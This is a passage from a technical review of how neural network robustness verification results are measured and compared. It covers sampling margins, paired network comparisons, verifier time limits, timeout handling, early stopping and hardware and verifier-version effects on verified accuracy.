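The margin of error is small because the uncertainty comes from only 6.58% of the images. The standard error of 45 out of 60 is 5.6 points, and multiplying it by 0.0658 gives 0.37 points, for a 95% margin of about ±0.7 points. A Wilson interval for 45 out of 60 gives nearly the same range, 70.2–71.6%. A simple random sample with every image decided would need about 15,000 images to reach the same margin. When the result is used to estimate accuracy on the data distribution, the first 10,000 images add sampling error, and the total margin is about ±1.1 points.

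The study must draw the follow-up images at random. If it picks those that look close to finishing, they will not represent the others, for the same reasons that timeouts differ from decided images. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel make the same point about business surveys in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*. They note that the usual measures of sampling error apply with a random subsample, but that without one it is debatable whether the businesses that respond still form a probability sample. A study should also fix $m$ before it sees any results, so that it cannot stop when the estimate looks good.

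Some of the follow-up images may still be undecided after ten hours. Surveys have the same problem, and Thompson and colleagues' adjustment assumes that the cases still missing after follow-up are missing at random. A verification study doesn't need that assumption, because it can bound the leftover images as before. Suppose the 60 images give 45 proofs, 9 counterexamples and 6 timeouts. The robust share of the 60 is then between 45/60 and 51/60, and the bounds on robust accuracy become

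$$0.6604 + 0.0658 \times \frac{45}{60} = 0.7098 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6604 + 0.0658 \times \frac{51}{60} = 0.7163.$$

The formula with $r/m$ now estimates only the lower bound, but the gap has shrunk from 6.58 points to 0.66. With Wilson limits for the follow-up sample, the range for the test set is 70.2–72.1%.

How well this works depends on how many of the follow-up runs finish. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* reports a favourable case from a mail survey in two American states, where response rates were only 27% and 39%. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,300 non-respondents, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and heard from more than 90%. They describe the combined sample as virtually unbiased. In verification, the equivalent of the money and shorter questionnaire would be a different verifier or a much longer time limit. If 90% of the follow-up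 images still time out, the method narrows the gap by at most a tenth, and sampling error offsets part of that gain.

Survey agencies still use the approach. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-response Follow-up in Social Surveys*, describe how the Canadian Social Survey limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample. Verification studies do not appear to have adopted it. Zhang and colleagues came close, but they ran their new attack on all 3,200 undecided images. They could have estimated its success rate from a random few hundred with much less computing, though they also wanted to find each counterexample.

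### Comparing two networks on the same images

Sampling error also affects comparisons between networks, but testing both on the same images helps reduce it. An image that is hard for one network is often hard for the other, so some of the error cancels out. Bowyer and colleagues make this point about tests of language models. They add that pairing can make the comparison less precise if one system tends to succeed on items where the other fails.

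Suppose a verifier proves 540 of 1,000 images robust for network 1 and 510 for network 2, a difference of 3 points. If each network had its own random 1,000 images, the 95% margin for the difference would be ±4.4 points, and the lead could easily be luck. On shared images, the individual results look like this:

| | Network 2 proved | Network 2 not proved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 proved | 480 | 60 | 540 |
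| Network 1 not proved | 30 | 430 | 460 |
| Total | 510 | 490 | 1,000 |

The 480 images with a proof for both networks and the 430 with a proof for neither contribute nothing to the difference. It comes entirely from the other 90 images, which split 60 to 30. McNemar's test compares this split with what a fair coin would give. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-30)^2}{90} = 10,$$

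and a value this large would occur by chance about once in 600 times if the networks had equal verified accuracy. The margin for the difference shrinks to ±1.9 points, so network 1's lead is between 1.1 and 4.9 points.

The test needs results for each image, because the totals of 540 and 510 would also fit a split of 30 to 0 or of 490 to 460, and the second split would give a margin of ±6 points. When results differ on only a few images, an exact version of the test replaces the formula with binomial probabilities for $b + c$ coin tosses. In simulations with at most 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard intervals for paired differences contained the true value too rarely in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian method instead.

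A significant result here applies only to verified accuracy with one verifier and one time limit. To test whether network 1 has higher robust accuracy, a study has to assume the worst about the undecided images, as the ranking rule for bounds does. It can count the images with a proof for network 1 and an error or counterexample for network 2, then count the images with no proof for network 1 and no error or counterexample for network 2. The first count minus the second, divided by $n$, is network 1's lower bound minus network 2's upper bound.

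Suppose network 2 has 20 undecided images in the example, and network 1 is proven robust on 10 of them. The two counts are then 50 and 40. Network 1 is certainly more robust on these 1,000 images, since its lower bound of 54% is above network 2's upper bound of 53%. But McNemar's statistic is only 1.1, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time, so the result may not hold for other images.

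The comparison of six CIFAR-10 networks on the same 200 images has the same weakness. The bounds ranked 5 of the 15 pairs, but three of those rankings are leads of only one or two images. CNN-B-Adv-4 beats CNN-A-Mix by two images, and CNN-A-Mix-4 beats CNN-A-Adv-4 by two and CNN-A-Adv by one. Even if no image favoured the losing network, a lead of two images would occur by chance half the time. CNN-B-Adv-4's leads of nine images over CNN-A-Adv-4 and eight over CNN-A-Adv could be significant. That depends on how many images favoured the other network, which the published totals do not show.

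## How the time limit changes verified accuracy

Verified accuracy depends on the verifier's time limit. Let $V(t)$ be the share of all $N$ test images that the verifier proves robust within $t$ seconds each, and let $U(t)$ be the upper bound on robust accuracy given the misclassified images and counterexamples found by then. As $t$ grows, $V$ can only rise and $U$ can only fall. With correct verdicts and unlimited time, both equal robust accuracy. A paper that reports verified accuracy at a 1,000-second limit gives one point on the $V$ curve, $V(1000)$.

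A study that records each image's verdict and run time can draw both curves from a single run. An image proved robust after 40 seconds counts towards $V$ at every limit from 40 seconds up, so a run with a 1,000-second limit also gives the results for a 100-second limit.

This works only if the verifier does the same things in the same order whatever the limit. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, ran α,β-CROWN with a limit of 600 seconds. On two small MNIST networks, it used the first 40% of that limit, or 240 seconds, to tighten bounds with an exact solver. If that share is fixed, a run with a limit of 100 seconds would move on after 40 seconds, and the 600-second records would give the wrong value for $V(100)$.

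### Reading a plot of solved problems

Papers that compare verifiers often plot the share of problems solved against time. "Solved" covers both proofs and counterexamples, so if misclassified images count as solved from the start, the plotted share is

$$S(t) = V(t) + 1 - U(t).$$

This curve rises towards 100%, and its distance from 100% is the gap between the bounds. It does not give verified accuracy, because a verifier that finds many counterexamples and few proofs can have a high $S$ and a low $V$.

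On such a plot, a vertical line at a chosen time limit shows how much each verifier solves by then, and a horizontal line at a chosen share shows how long each one needs to reach that share. Some papers swap the axes and sort the runs from fastest to slowest, so the better verifier has the curve that is lower and further to the right.

Bunel and colleagues used such plots to compare their branch-and-bound methods with earlier verifiers. One test had 188 properties of ACAS, a system of neural networks that recommends manoeuvres to keep aircraft from colliding. Reluplex, a 2017 verifier by Guy Katz and colleagues, solved 149 of them (79.26%) with a two-hour limit per property. The best branch-and-bound method solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour. The plot also shows that this method reached 79.26% in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took, or on the order of a minute.

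On a subset of 20 properties, the new method took an average of 1.81 seconds per case in the search, against 0.30 for Reluplex, but it had far fewer cases to examine because its bounds and splits were better. Some of its lead may also come from a faster solver for linear programs, which Reluplex did not use.

The time limit also determines whether a comparison can separate the methods. On another of their tests, 500 problems about colliding vehicles, most methods solved everything in about 10 seconds, so any limit above that leaves those methods tied.

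A time limit can also be too short for the search to make much progress. On an MNIST network with 4,804 units, each linear program took more than 2 seconds, so a one-hour limit allowed fewer than 1,800 of them. Bunel and colleagues wanted to compare rules for choosing splits, which requires enough splits for the differences to add up, so they built a smaller version with 1,226 units. Each linear program then took 0.17 seconds, and an hour allowed about 21,000.

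Many plots use a logarithmic time axis because run times vary widely. On such an axis, a straight rising line means that each tenfold increase in the limit lets the verifier solve the same number of additional problems. Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 seconds then gains no more than raising it from 10 to 100, though it adds ten times as much time per problem. A flat stretch means the verifier solved nothing new over that period, but the unsolved images may still be robust.

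### From 1,000 seconds to 100

Kaulen and colleagues tested the effect of the time limit in their 2026 study of certified training. For each of four training methods, they had a Pareto front, the set of networks with the best trade-offs between ordinary and verified accuracy. A network is on the front if no other network is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They verified these networks using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, then checked which networks would be on the front at shorter limits.

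On CIFAR-10, a limit of 100 seconds kept essentially the same fronts. The main text describes them as preserved, while the appendix says more cautiously that 100 seconds recovered most of the networks on them. TinyImageNet needed 250 seconds. The savings in total verification time were:

| Test | Training method | Shorter limit | Hours at 1,000 s | Hours at shorter limit | Reduction | Largest possible reduction |
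|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 100 s | 1,311 | 208 | 6.3-fold | 10-fold |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 100 s | 1,585 | 227 | 7.0-fold | 10-fold |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 250 s | 208 | 119 | 1.7-fold | 4-fold |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 250 s | 888 | 445 | 2.0-fold | 4-fold |

SABR, like MTL-IBP, is a training method that combines interval bounds with adversarial examples.

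The paper says that the shorter limit on CIFAR-10 reduced computing by more than an order of magnitude, but its own figures show six- to sevenfold cuts. A cut of more than tenfold is impossible, because a run that would take $t$ seconds without a limit takes $\min(t, 1000)$ seconds at the long limit and $\min(t, 100)$ at the short one, and the second is never less than a tenth of the first. The cut reaches tenfold only if every image runs for at least 1,000 seconds. The actual cut is smaller because images that finish within 100 seconds take the same time at both limits.

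Longer time limits moved the fronts towards higher verified accuracy, mostly without changing their shape much. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that short limits are enough to find the best networks, but that final results in papers still need long limits to reach the highest verified accuracy.

The ranking stays the same under a shorter time limit when the networks lose similar numbers of proofs. Suppose networks A and B have the same ordinary accuracy, and their verified accuracies at 100 seconds are 62.0% and 61.5%. If a longer limit adds 0.5 points for A and 0.8 for B, A still leads by 62.5% to 62.3%. If it adds 2 points for B instead, B leads by 63.5% to 62.5%, and the Pareto front at 100 seconds contained the wrong network. The order changes whenever the trailing network's gain exceeds the leader's by more than the lead at the shorter limit.

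Most of the reordering of networks on CIFAR-10 seems to happen early in the search. For the ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, the incomplete verifier's ranking, which involves no search, had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the ranking after 1,000 seconds of complete verification. Yet 100 seconds of search was enough to recover most or all of the front.

The experiment is fairly narrow evidence, because all its networks used the standard CNN7 architecture and each front contained between 2 and 13 of them. The MTL-IBP front on TinyImageNet had only two, so a shorter limit could change little there.

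Kaulen and colleagues warn that a short limit may favour smaller networks. In their preliminary comparison of five architectures on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 300 seconds, the wide CNN7 did very well, but the standard CNN7 made up more than half of the SABR front, and the small CNN5 appeared on two fronts. They note that the wider networks might have done better still with more time. One reason is that larger networks take more memory, so the verifier handled 512 cases at once on the wide CNN7 and 1,024 on the standard one. In the six-network run that Ladner and colleagues describe, the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had more than twice as many timeouts as the standard one even at 1,000 seconds, which is consistent with this concern.

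Kaulen and colleagues also object to raising the time limit ever further to improve results. Verification at this scale takes so much computing that only well-equipped groups can take part, and some of the verified accuracy in recent papers comes from giving the verifier more time. Kaulen and colleagues want training methods to aim instead for networks that need little computing to verify. They point out that the differences between methods were still visible under much shorter limits.

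The argument is convincing for comparing training methods on one architecture, but weaker for measuring the robust accuracy of a particular network, because the longer limit still narrows the gap there. Rewarding fast verification also has a drawback, since a network can become easier to verify without becoming more robust, as Xiao and colleagues showed.

### What the clock covers

Two studies with a limit of 120 seconds may not give the verifier the same amount of time, because the clock can start at different points. Xiao and colleagues used the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which works in two steps. It first builds the problem, including the limits on each ReLU's input, and then searches for a solution. They report the two times separately:

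| Stability-trained network | Mean build time | Mean solve time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, small | 4.98 s | 0.49 s | 5.47 s |
| MNIST, 0.1, large | 156.74 s | 0.27 s | 157.01 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, small | 38.84 s | 22.33 s | 61.17 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, large | 401.72 s | 20.14 s | 421.86 s |

The 120-second limit must have applied only to the solve step. If it had also covered the build step, an image with the average build time for either large network would have timed out before the search began.

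Solve times alone also give the wrong impression of which networks are quick to verify. By that measure, the two large networks were slightly faster than the small ones. With build time included, they were about 29 times slower on MNIST and 7 times slower on CIFAR-10. The large networks' figures come from fewer images, but that can't explain differences of this size. The paper focuses on solve time, treating it as the part directly related to verification.

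Leaving out the build time also hides the extra time that some settings take. Xiao and colleagues used linear programs to compute bounds for each ReLU, which took longer than interval arithmetic but made the search easier. If the time limit covers only solving, a study can move work from the search into the build step and raise verified accuracy without appearing to use more time. That may well be a good use of computing, but readers need both times to judge it.

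Start-up has a similar but smaller effect. Before verification begins, the computer has to load the software and the network and prepare the graphics processor, if there is one. Suppose this takes 10 seconds and the verifier restarts for each image. If start-up counts toward the time limit, it uses 1% of a 1,000-second limit but 10% of a 100-second one. If it doesn't count, 10,000 images still need nearly 28 hours of start-up that no run time includes. Loading once and then verifying all the images avoids most of this.

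Time limits also differ in whether they apply to wall-clock time or processor time. Wall-clock time is elapsed time. Processor time is the total time used by all cores, so eight cores working for 10 seconds use 80 seconds of it. Bunel and colleagues ran each verifier on a single core, where the two are nearly the same. The 2025 study by Kaulen and colleagues gave each run 28 cores and a graphics processor for 600 seconds of wall-clock time. That allows up to 16,800 seconds of processor time, not counting the graphics processor.

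König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, explains why verifiers that run on different hardware are hard to compare. A verifier that runs on ordinary processors can work on one image per core, so a single machine handles many images at once. A verifier built for graphics processors uses a whole device for one image, and these devices usually cost more to run. König therefore analysed the two groups together and separately.

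Suppose a study runs a verifier on 28 hard images with a 28-core machine, and every image times out at 600 seconds. If the images run one after another on all the cores, the study takes 4.7 hours and each image gets 16,800 seconds of processor time. If they run side by side on one core each, the study takes 10 minutes and each image gets 600 seconds. The study would report a 600-second timeout in both cases. Core speed also matters, so equal processor time on two machines can mean unequal amounts of work.

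### Average run times when some runs are stopped

A stopped run would have taken longer than the limit, but how much longer is unknown. There are three common ways to include such runs in an average.

- Count each one at the limit. The result is the average time the study actually spent per image, and a lower bound on the average it would have needed to decide them all.
- Leave them out, and average only the runs that finished.
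- Count each one at a multiple of the limit as a penalty. With a factor of two, the result is known as PAR2, short for penalised average run time.

Xiao and colleagues count each stopped run as taking the full time limit. Their slowest network had a mean solve time of 2,970 seconds under a one-hour limit, with 77 of 100 images undecided. Those 77 contribute $77 \times 3600 / 100 = 2772$ seconds to the mean. The other 23 contribute about 198, so they averaged roughly 860 seconds each, which would be the mean if stopped runs were left out. PAR2, which counts stopped runs at twice the limit, would give about 5,740. Most of the 2,970 seconds therefore comes from the limit, and a longer limit would have raised the mean.

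Excluding stopped runs can even rank the verifiers incorrectly. The 2025 study ran three verifiers on the same 947 images, which an MNIST network with eight layers of 100 units classified correctly. The averages below come from its published counts and total times, assuming each unsolved run used the full 600 seconds.

| Verifier | Solved | Finished runs only | Stopped runs counted at 600 s | PAR2 |
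|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 767 | 53 s | 157 s | 271 s |
| VeriNet | 501 | 17 s | 291 s | 574 s |
| Oval | 387 | 13 s | 360 s | 715 s |

Oval looks four times as fast as α,β-CROWN when the average includes only finished runs, although it solved about half as many problems. It solved mostly quick problems, and its average leaves out the 560 it failed to solve. The other two averages rank the verifiers in the same order as the number of problems solved.

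PAR2 combines speed and success in a single number, which is convenient for ranking verifiers. However, the factor of two is a convention, and the result does not estimate running time. The median is sometimes more useful because it does not depend on how stopped runs are treated, as long as fewer than half of the runs are stopped. In this example, Oval's median is known only to be more than 600 seconds.

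Mean solve times that count each timed-out run as lasting the full time limit can be compared only if the limits are the same. Xiao and colleagues report that a penalty on large weights cut the mean solve time of an MNIST network from 2,970 to 22 seconds, a 135-fold drop. But the limit was 3,600 seconds for the first network and 120 for the second. The verifier left 13.81% of the second network's images undecided, and these contribute 16.6 of the 22 seconds. If all of them had run for 3,600 seconds without a verdict, the mean would have been about 503 seconds. The speed-up at equal limits is therefore between 6-fold and 135-fold, leaving aside the effect of using different sets of images.

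The mean solve time also depends on which images it includes. Xiao and colleagues' control network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a mean solve time of 82.91 seconds and an ordinary accuracy of 50.69%. If misclassified images took no time, the mean over all images could not exceed $0.5069 \times 120 = 60.8$ seconds under the 120-second limit. So either the mean leaves out the misclassified images or the verifier spent time on them. For a network that gets half its images wrong, counting those images as zero seconds instead of leaving them out can halve the mean.

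### Stopping runs that are likely to time out

Kaulen and colleagues (2025) tried to save computing time by predicting early which runs would time out. Every 10 seconds, a classifier estimates whether the verifier will settle the image within the 600-second limit. If the classifier is at least 99% confident that it won't, the run stops and the image stays undecided.

Each 10-second checkpoint has its own classifier, a random forest that combines the votes of 200 decision trees. Some inputs are fixed from the start, such as the number of unstable ReLUs, the first bounds and how close an attack came to succeeding. Others change during the search, including the number of cases examined, the share already proved and the current bounds. For α,β-CROWN, the most useful inputs were mostly those describing the search's progress.

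Kaulen and colleagues tested the method on 11 benchmarks with up to three verifiers, for a total of 27 combinations. Early stopping cut run time by 64% on average. The classifiers correctly flagged 84% of the timeouts and wrongly flagged 5% of the problems that the verifier would have solved after the first checkpoint. Across all combinations, the published counts add up to 41 lost decisions out of 13,348, or 0.3%.

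A lower confidence threshold saves more time and loses more decisions. These are the totals for α,β-CROWN over the 11 benchmarks:

| Confidence needed to stop a run | Hours on a graphics processor | Share of full time | Decisions lost (of 5,785) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 325.8 | 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 71.4 | 22% | 17 (0.3%) |
| 90% | 48.9 | 15% | 41 (0.7%) |
| 50% | 35.1 | 11% | 160 (2.8%) |

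Going from 99% to 50% saves another 36 hours but loses 143 more decisions. That may be worthwhile for a rough comparison of many networks, but probably not for a final figure, because 99% already gives most of the saving.

Stopping a verifier early cannot create a false proof, so the bounds on robust accuracy remain valid, and lost decisions only widen the gap between them. Only lost proofs lower verified accuracy. The published counts do not separate these from lost counterexamples, so some of the lost decisions may not affect it.

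Early stopping is most useful where timeouts are common. On a small convolutional MNIST network, α,β-CROWN decided 979 of 980 images without early stopping. With early stopping, it decided 969 and saved about 16 minutes in total. Only one image had timed out, so the classifier had little to learn from and almost no time to save. On a benchmark of 500 CIFAR-10 problems, early stopping cut α,β-CROWN's time from 51.7 hours to 2.5 and lost one decision out of 193.

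The time savings may be smaller in practice. Kaulen and colleagues simulated early stopping on records of complete runs, and they trained the classifiers on four-fifths of the problems in each benchmark to predict the remaining fifth. A study that did the same for a new network would have to run the training problems to the time limit first, so it could save time only on the last fifth of its images. A 78% saving on those would be about 16% overall. A smaller training set would save more, if it were still large enough to give reliable predictions. Training the classifier itself takes less than a quarter of a second. Reusing a classifier trained on another network would avoid most of the full runs, but Kaulen and colleagues did not test whether this works.

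Predicting a timeout is easier than predicting a run time. Kaulen and colleagues also tried to estimate each problem's run time after the first 10 seconds. For α,β-CROWN, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times ranged from 0.95 on one benchmark to −0.37 on another, and they judged the estimates too unreliable to use. König also concludes that timeouts at a given limit are predictable, while precise run times seem impossible to predict.

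The classifier predicts only whether a run will finish within the time limit used in training. A run stopped after 20 seconds because it looks unlikely to finish within 600 might still finish within 1,000. A study that later raises its limit would have to restart or resume those runs and retrain the classifier on some complete runs at the new limit.

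## How hardware and software change verified accuracy

The amount of computation a verifier completes in 1,000 seconds can vary greatly with the machine, the program and the program's settings. Two studies can therefore report different verified accuracy for the same network, images and time limit per image.

### How much search fits into a second

Branch and bound keeps a list of cases that still need a bound. Current verifiers usually process these cases in batches on a graphics processor (GPU), which can do the same matrix calculations for many cases at once. If a batch holds $B$ cases and takes $\tau$ seconds, the verifier processes at most $Bt/\tau$ cases in $t$ seconds. A faster GPU reduces $\tau$, and more memory allows a larger $B$ because the GPU must store separate bounds on the network's units for each case.

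The batch size for a single verifier can vary widely. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes running tens of thousands of cases on the GPU at once. In their 2026 study of certified training, Kaulen and colleagues used the largest batch their hardware allowed. For the standard CNN7 network, this was 1,024 cases on CIFAR-10 but only 16 on TinyImageNet, where the images have four times as many pixels.

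Suppose that a batch of 1,024 cases takes half a second, and that proving an image robust takes a full tree of 20 successive splits, or about 2.1 million cases. The verifier needs roughly 1,030 seconds, slightly over a 1,000-second limit. A machine 5% faster would finish the proof within the limit. A GPU that fits only 256 cases per batch, and takes the same half second for each batch, would need more than an hour.

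Extra speed helps less on harder images. Each further level of splits doubles the number of cases, so a machine ten times as fast gets only about 3.3 levels deeper in the same time ($\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$).

Other parts of a verifier run on ordinary processor cores. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass the problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, which treats the on/off state of each unstable ReLU as a yes-or-no variable. The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues uses this method throughout. A better GPU does not speed up this kind of solver, but extra cores can, because the solver can explore several branches at once. So no single factor converts seconds on one machine into seconds on another. The conversion depends on which part of the verifier takes the most time for each image.

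Deng, He and colleagues (2026) show in *FOCUSBRANCH* how much a comparison can depend on parallel hardware. Their verifier, FocusBranch, handles perturbations that change a few pixels by any amount, instead of every pixel by up to ε. They compared it with an earlier tool, CoVerD+top-t-GP, on a server with four GPUs, mostly with a time limit of 1,800 seconds. They ran both tools again with the same time limits on one GPU, bounding one case at a time. The table totals each tool's proofs for the networks used in both experiments.

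| Networks | Tool | Proofs with four GPUs | Proofs with one GPU, one case at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | FocusBranch | 567 | 292 |
| Fully connected | CoVerD+top-t-GP | 249 | 197 |
| Convolutional | FocusBranch | 453 | 140 |
| Convolutional | CoVerD+top-t-GP | 267 | 155 |

On the convolutional networks, the ranking reverses. Deng and colleagues attribute FocusBranch's speed there mainly to batching, which the older tool cannot do. On the fully connected networks, FocusBranch stays ahead because it needs to check fewer cases. The hardware effect measured in the second experiment is slightly too large, because Deng and colleagues also cut the number of samples FocusBranch uses to plan its search. Three of the older tool's 267 proofs come from another paper's runs on a different machine.

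A different machine can even change the search. FocusBranch measures how long it takes to bound sample cases and picks the plan with the shortest predicted time. Deng and colleagues found that small timing errors could change the plan, so repeated runs on the same image took different amounts of time. They reduced the problem by fitting smooth curves to the measurements. But the true times also differ between machines, so the verifier may still choose a different plan on another one.

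### Setups behind published figures

The setups in published studies are far apart:

| Study | Processor cores | GPU | Limit per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tjeng and colleagues | 8 | None | 1,200 s |
| Xiao and colleagues | 8 | None | 120 s |
| Kaulen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 14 | One H100 | 1,000 s |
| Kaulen and colleagues, MNIST | 24 | One H100 | 300 s |
| Deng and colleagues, most networks | 48 | Four H100s | 1,800 s |
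| 2026 competition, CIFAR-100 | 32 (virtual) | One A10G | 100 s |

Deng and colleagues used H100s, which are data-centre GPUs, with 80 GB of memory each. The A10G is a smaller data-centre GPU with 24 GB.

Tjeng and colleagues allowed up to 9,600 core-seconds per image, while Xiao and colleagues allowed up to 960. Kaulen and colleagues allowed up to 14,000 core-seconds for CIFAR-10, plus 1,000 seconds on an H100. Their time limit is shorter than that of Tjeng and colleagues, but it allows far more computing. A verifier built for GPUs could also do much more in the competition's 100 seconds than Xiao and colleagues could in their 120.

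Core counts also don't show how many cores were in use, and a verifier that spends most of its time on the GPU may leave most of them idle. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), α,β-CROWN had 96 cores, one A100 (an older data-centre GPU) and up to 128 GB of memory for each benchmark. Without knowing how many of those cores were busy, a reader cannot tell whether 32 would have produced the same results.

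### A gain from training or from verification

The choice of verifier can matter more than the hardware. Wang and colleagues ran five verifiers on one MNIST network and got verified accuracies from 18.2% to 62.0%. Kaulen and colleagues list two published results for an MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. An incomplete verifier proved 51.35% of the images robust, and a complete one proved 63.24%. The gap is smaller for the MTL-IBP network at 8/255, where the two figures are 34.64% and 35.44%.

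Papers on certified training have used different complete verifiers. Earlier ones used OVAL or MN-BaB, and Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN. When a new paper reports a higher figure than an old one, the gain can therefore come from the network, the verifier or both. Let $V(n, v)$ be the verified accuracy of network $n$ with verifier and setup $v$. Then

$$V(\text{new}, \text{new}) - V(\text{old}, \text{old}) = \underbrace{V(\text{new}, \text{new}) - V(\text{old}, \text{new})}_{\text{change of network}} + \underbrace{V(\text{old}, \text{new}) - V(\text{old}, \text{old})}_{\text{change of verifier}}.$$

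$V(\text{old}, \text{new})$ is the old network's verified accuracy with the new verifier. A paper that copies the old network's published figure does not measure this, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the new network and how much from the new verifier.

Ordinary accuracy gives a partial clue, because it does not depend on the verifier. Here are some of Kaulen and colleagues' comparisons with the papers that introduced each method:

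| Test | Method | Ordinary accuracy, old → new | Verified accuracy, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% → 79.95% | 63.24% → 63.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% → 81.96% | 62.84% → 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% → 55.29% | 35.44% → 34.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56% → 39.80% | 26.09% → 30.45% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85% → 40.61% | 20.46% → 28.86% |

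The new SABR network's ordinary accuracy on TinyImageNet is almost 12 points higher, so training clearly improved it. Better training probably also explains most of its gain in verified accuracy. The cause is much less clear in the first row, where ordinary accuracy fell slightly and verified accuracy rose by 0.75 points. A stronger verifier could explain that rise without any improvement in the network.

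### Retraining the published configurations

A gain could also come from different training code. To test this, Kaulen and colleagues took the best training settings from earlier papers and trained new networks with their own library, CTRAIN. They ran an incomplete verifier on these copies, along with an attack to give an upper bound. The published SABR figures came from a complete verifier, and the CROWN-IBP ones came from a different architecture and a longer training schedule. The other two methods allow a closer comparison:

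| Test | Method | Published | Retrained copy | Difference (points) | Copy's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 51.35% | 50.09% | −1.26 | 68.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 52.85% | 53.21% | +0.36 | 57.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 34.64% | 32.33% | −2.31 | 38.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.97% | 33.63% | −1.34 | 36.93% |

Kaulen and colleagues call the differences negligible, but three of the four are well above half a point, the threshold they use elsewhere. The direction of the differences still supports their main conclusion, because their code mostly produced slightly lower figures than the original code and so is unlikely to explain why their newly tuned networks did better.

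The experiment did not include α,β-CROWN's complete search on the copies, so it cannot separate the effects of training from those of verification. For the SABR copy at 2/255, the incomplete verifier proved 46.29% of the images robust, and the attack gave an upper bound of 64.06%. The original paper reported 62.84% with a complete verifier, so the copy could match the original or be far less robust.

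### Differences within half a point

Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences of up to 0.5 points from earlier results, because that was the largest standard deviation between three training runs with different random seeds. That threshold is a sensible minimum, but it is lenient for the configurations that vary the most. A comparison between two single training runs contains the random error of both. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference has one of

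$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71 \text{ points},$$

and a 95% margin of about ±1.4 points. The 0.75-point gain for MTL-IBP at 2/255 passes the 0.5-point threshold but falls inside this margin. For configurations that vary less, 0.5 may be strict enough. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For normally distributed results, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times as large.

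Selecting the best networks biases results upward. Kaulen and colleagues trained each candidate once during their search and kept the best, so some networks probably made the list because of a lucky run. They acknowledge this and say that repeating every run would take too much compute. They add that GPU computations can vary noticeably even with the same seed.

The threshold accounts only for randomness in training. Changing the verifier usually shifts verified accuracy in the same direction for a whole group of networks, so averaging over more training runs would not remove the shift.

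### Versions and settings

A verifier can change a great deal while keeping the same name. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team describes a new technique that rules out parts of cases early. It cut the total running time on stability problems for neural controllers by more than 50%. If image problems gained as much, a 100-second limit with the new version would be equivalent to a limit of more than 200 seconds with the old one. The team publishes a main version and a separate one for reproducing its competition results, so the name "α,β-CROWN" alone does not identify the program.

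New verifiers also catch up quickly. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak wrote the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it came second in the 2026 competition. A verified accuracy from a few years ago may reflect the limits of the verifiers available then more than the robustness of the network.

Some settings hardly matter. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, α,β-CROWN tried out possible splits before choosing one for the first 1, 5 or 10 splits of each search, then switched to a rule that needs less computation. All three settings solved the same number of problems in each of six groups of image problems. Mean times changed by up to about 18%, which would matter only for images close to the time limit.

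Other changes do affect how many images the verifier decides. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* describes a method for working out how fixing one ReLU's state determines the states of others. Adding it to α,β-CROWN solved more of the robust problems on all four image benchmarks and cut the average time. The number of counterexamples did not change, because the attack that α,β-CROWN runs first had already found all of them. Verified accuracy would therefore rise, and the upper bound on robust accuracy would stay the same.

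Kaulen and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN needs careful tuning for strong results, but they kept its standard settings, apart from the batch size, to avoid favouring one training method or architecture. Every network gets the same treatment, though the defaults may still favour networks similar to those the developers chose them for. Tuning the verifier separately for each network would give tighter lower bounds, but a fair comparison would then require the same tuning effort for each one.

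Input scaling can also affect verified accuracy. Deng and colleagues left the auto_LiRPA library out of their comparison because it marked images as verified despite known counterexamples. Its code for few-pixel changes assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1, but some of the networks took rescaled inputs. The method itself is correct, so a description of it would not reveal the fault.

### Copying figures from other papers

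When rerunning an old verifier is impractical, papers often copy its published results. Deng and colleagues did this for one CIFAR-10 network with ten test images, because the earlier tool needed to run 50 integer-programming problems at once, which their machine could not handle. They took the times from the earlier paper and counted every image that took longer than 1,800 seconds, their own limit, as a timeout. They left out the mean time and stated that the results were not directly comparable, because the hardware differed.

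This adjustment works only for shortening the time limit. An image that took 2,500 seconds would be undecided at a limit of 1,800, unless the verifier plans its search around the limit. But a run that stopped without a result at 1,800 seconds might or might not have finished by 2,500, so a study that copies results from a paper with a shorter limit cannot fill in the missing verdicts.

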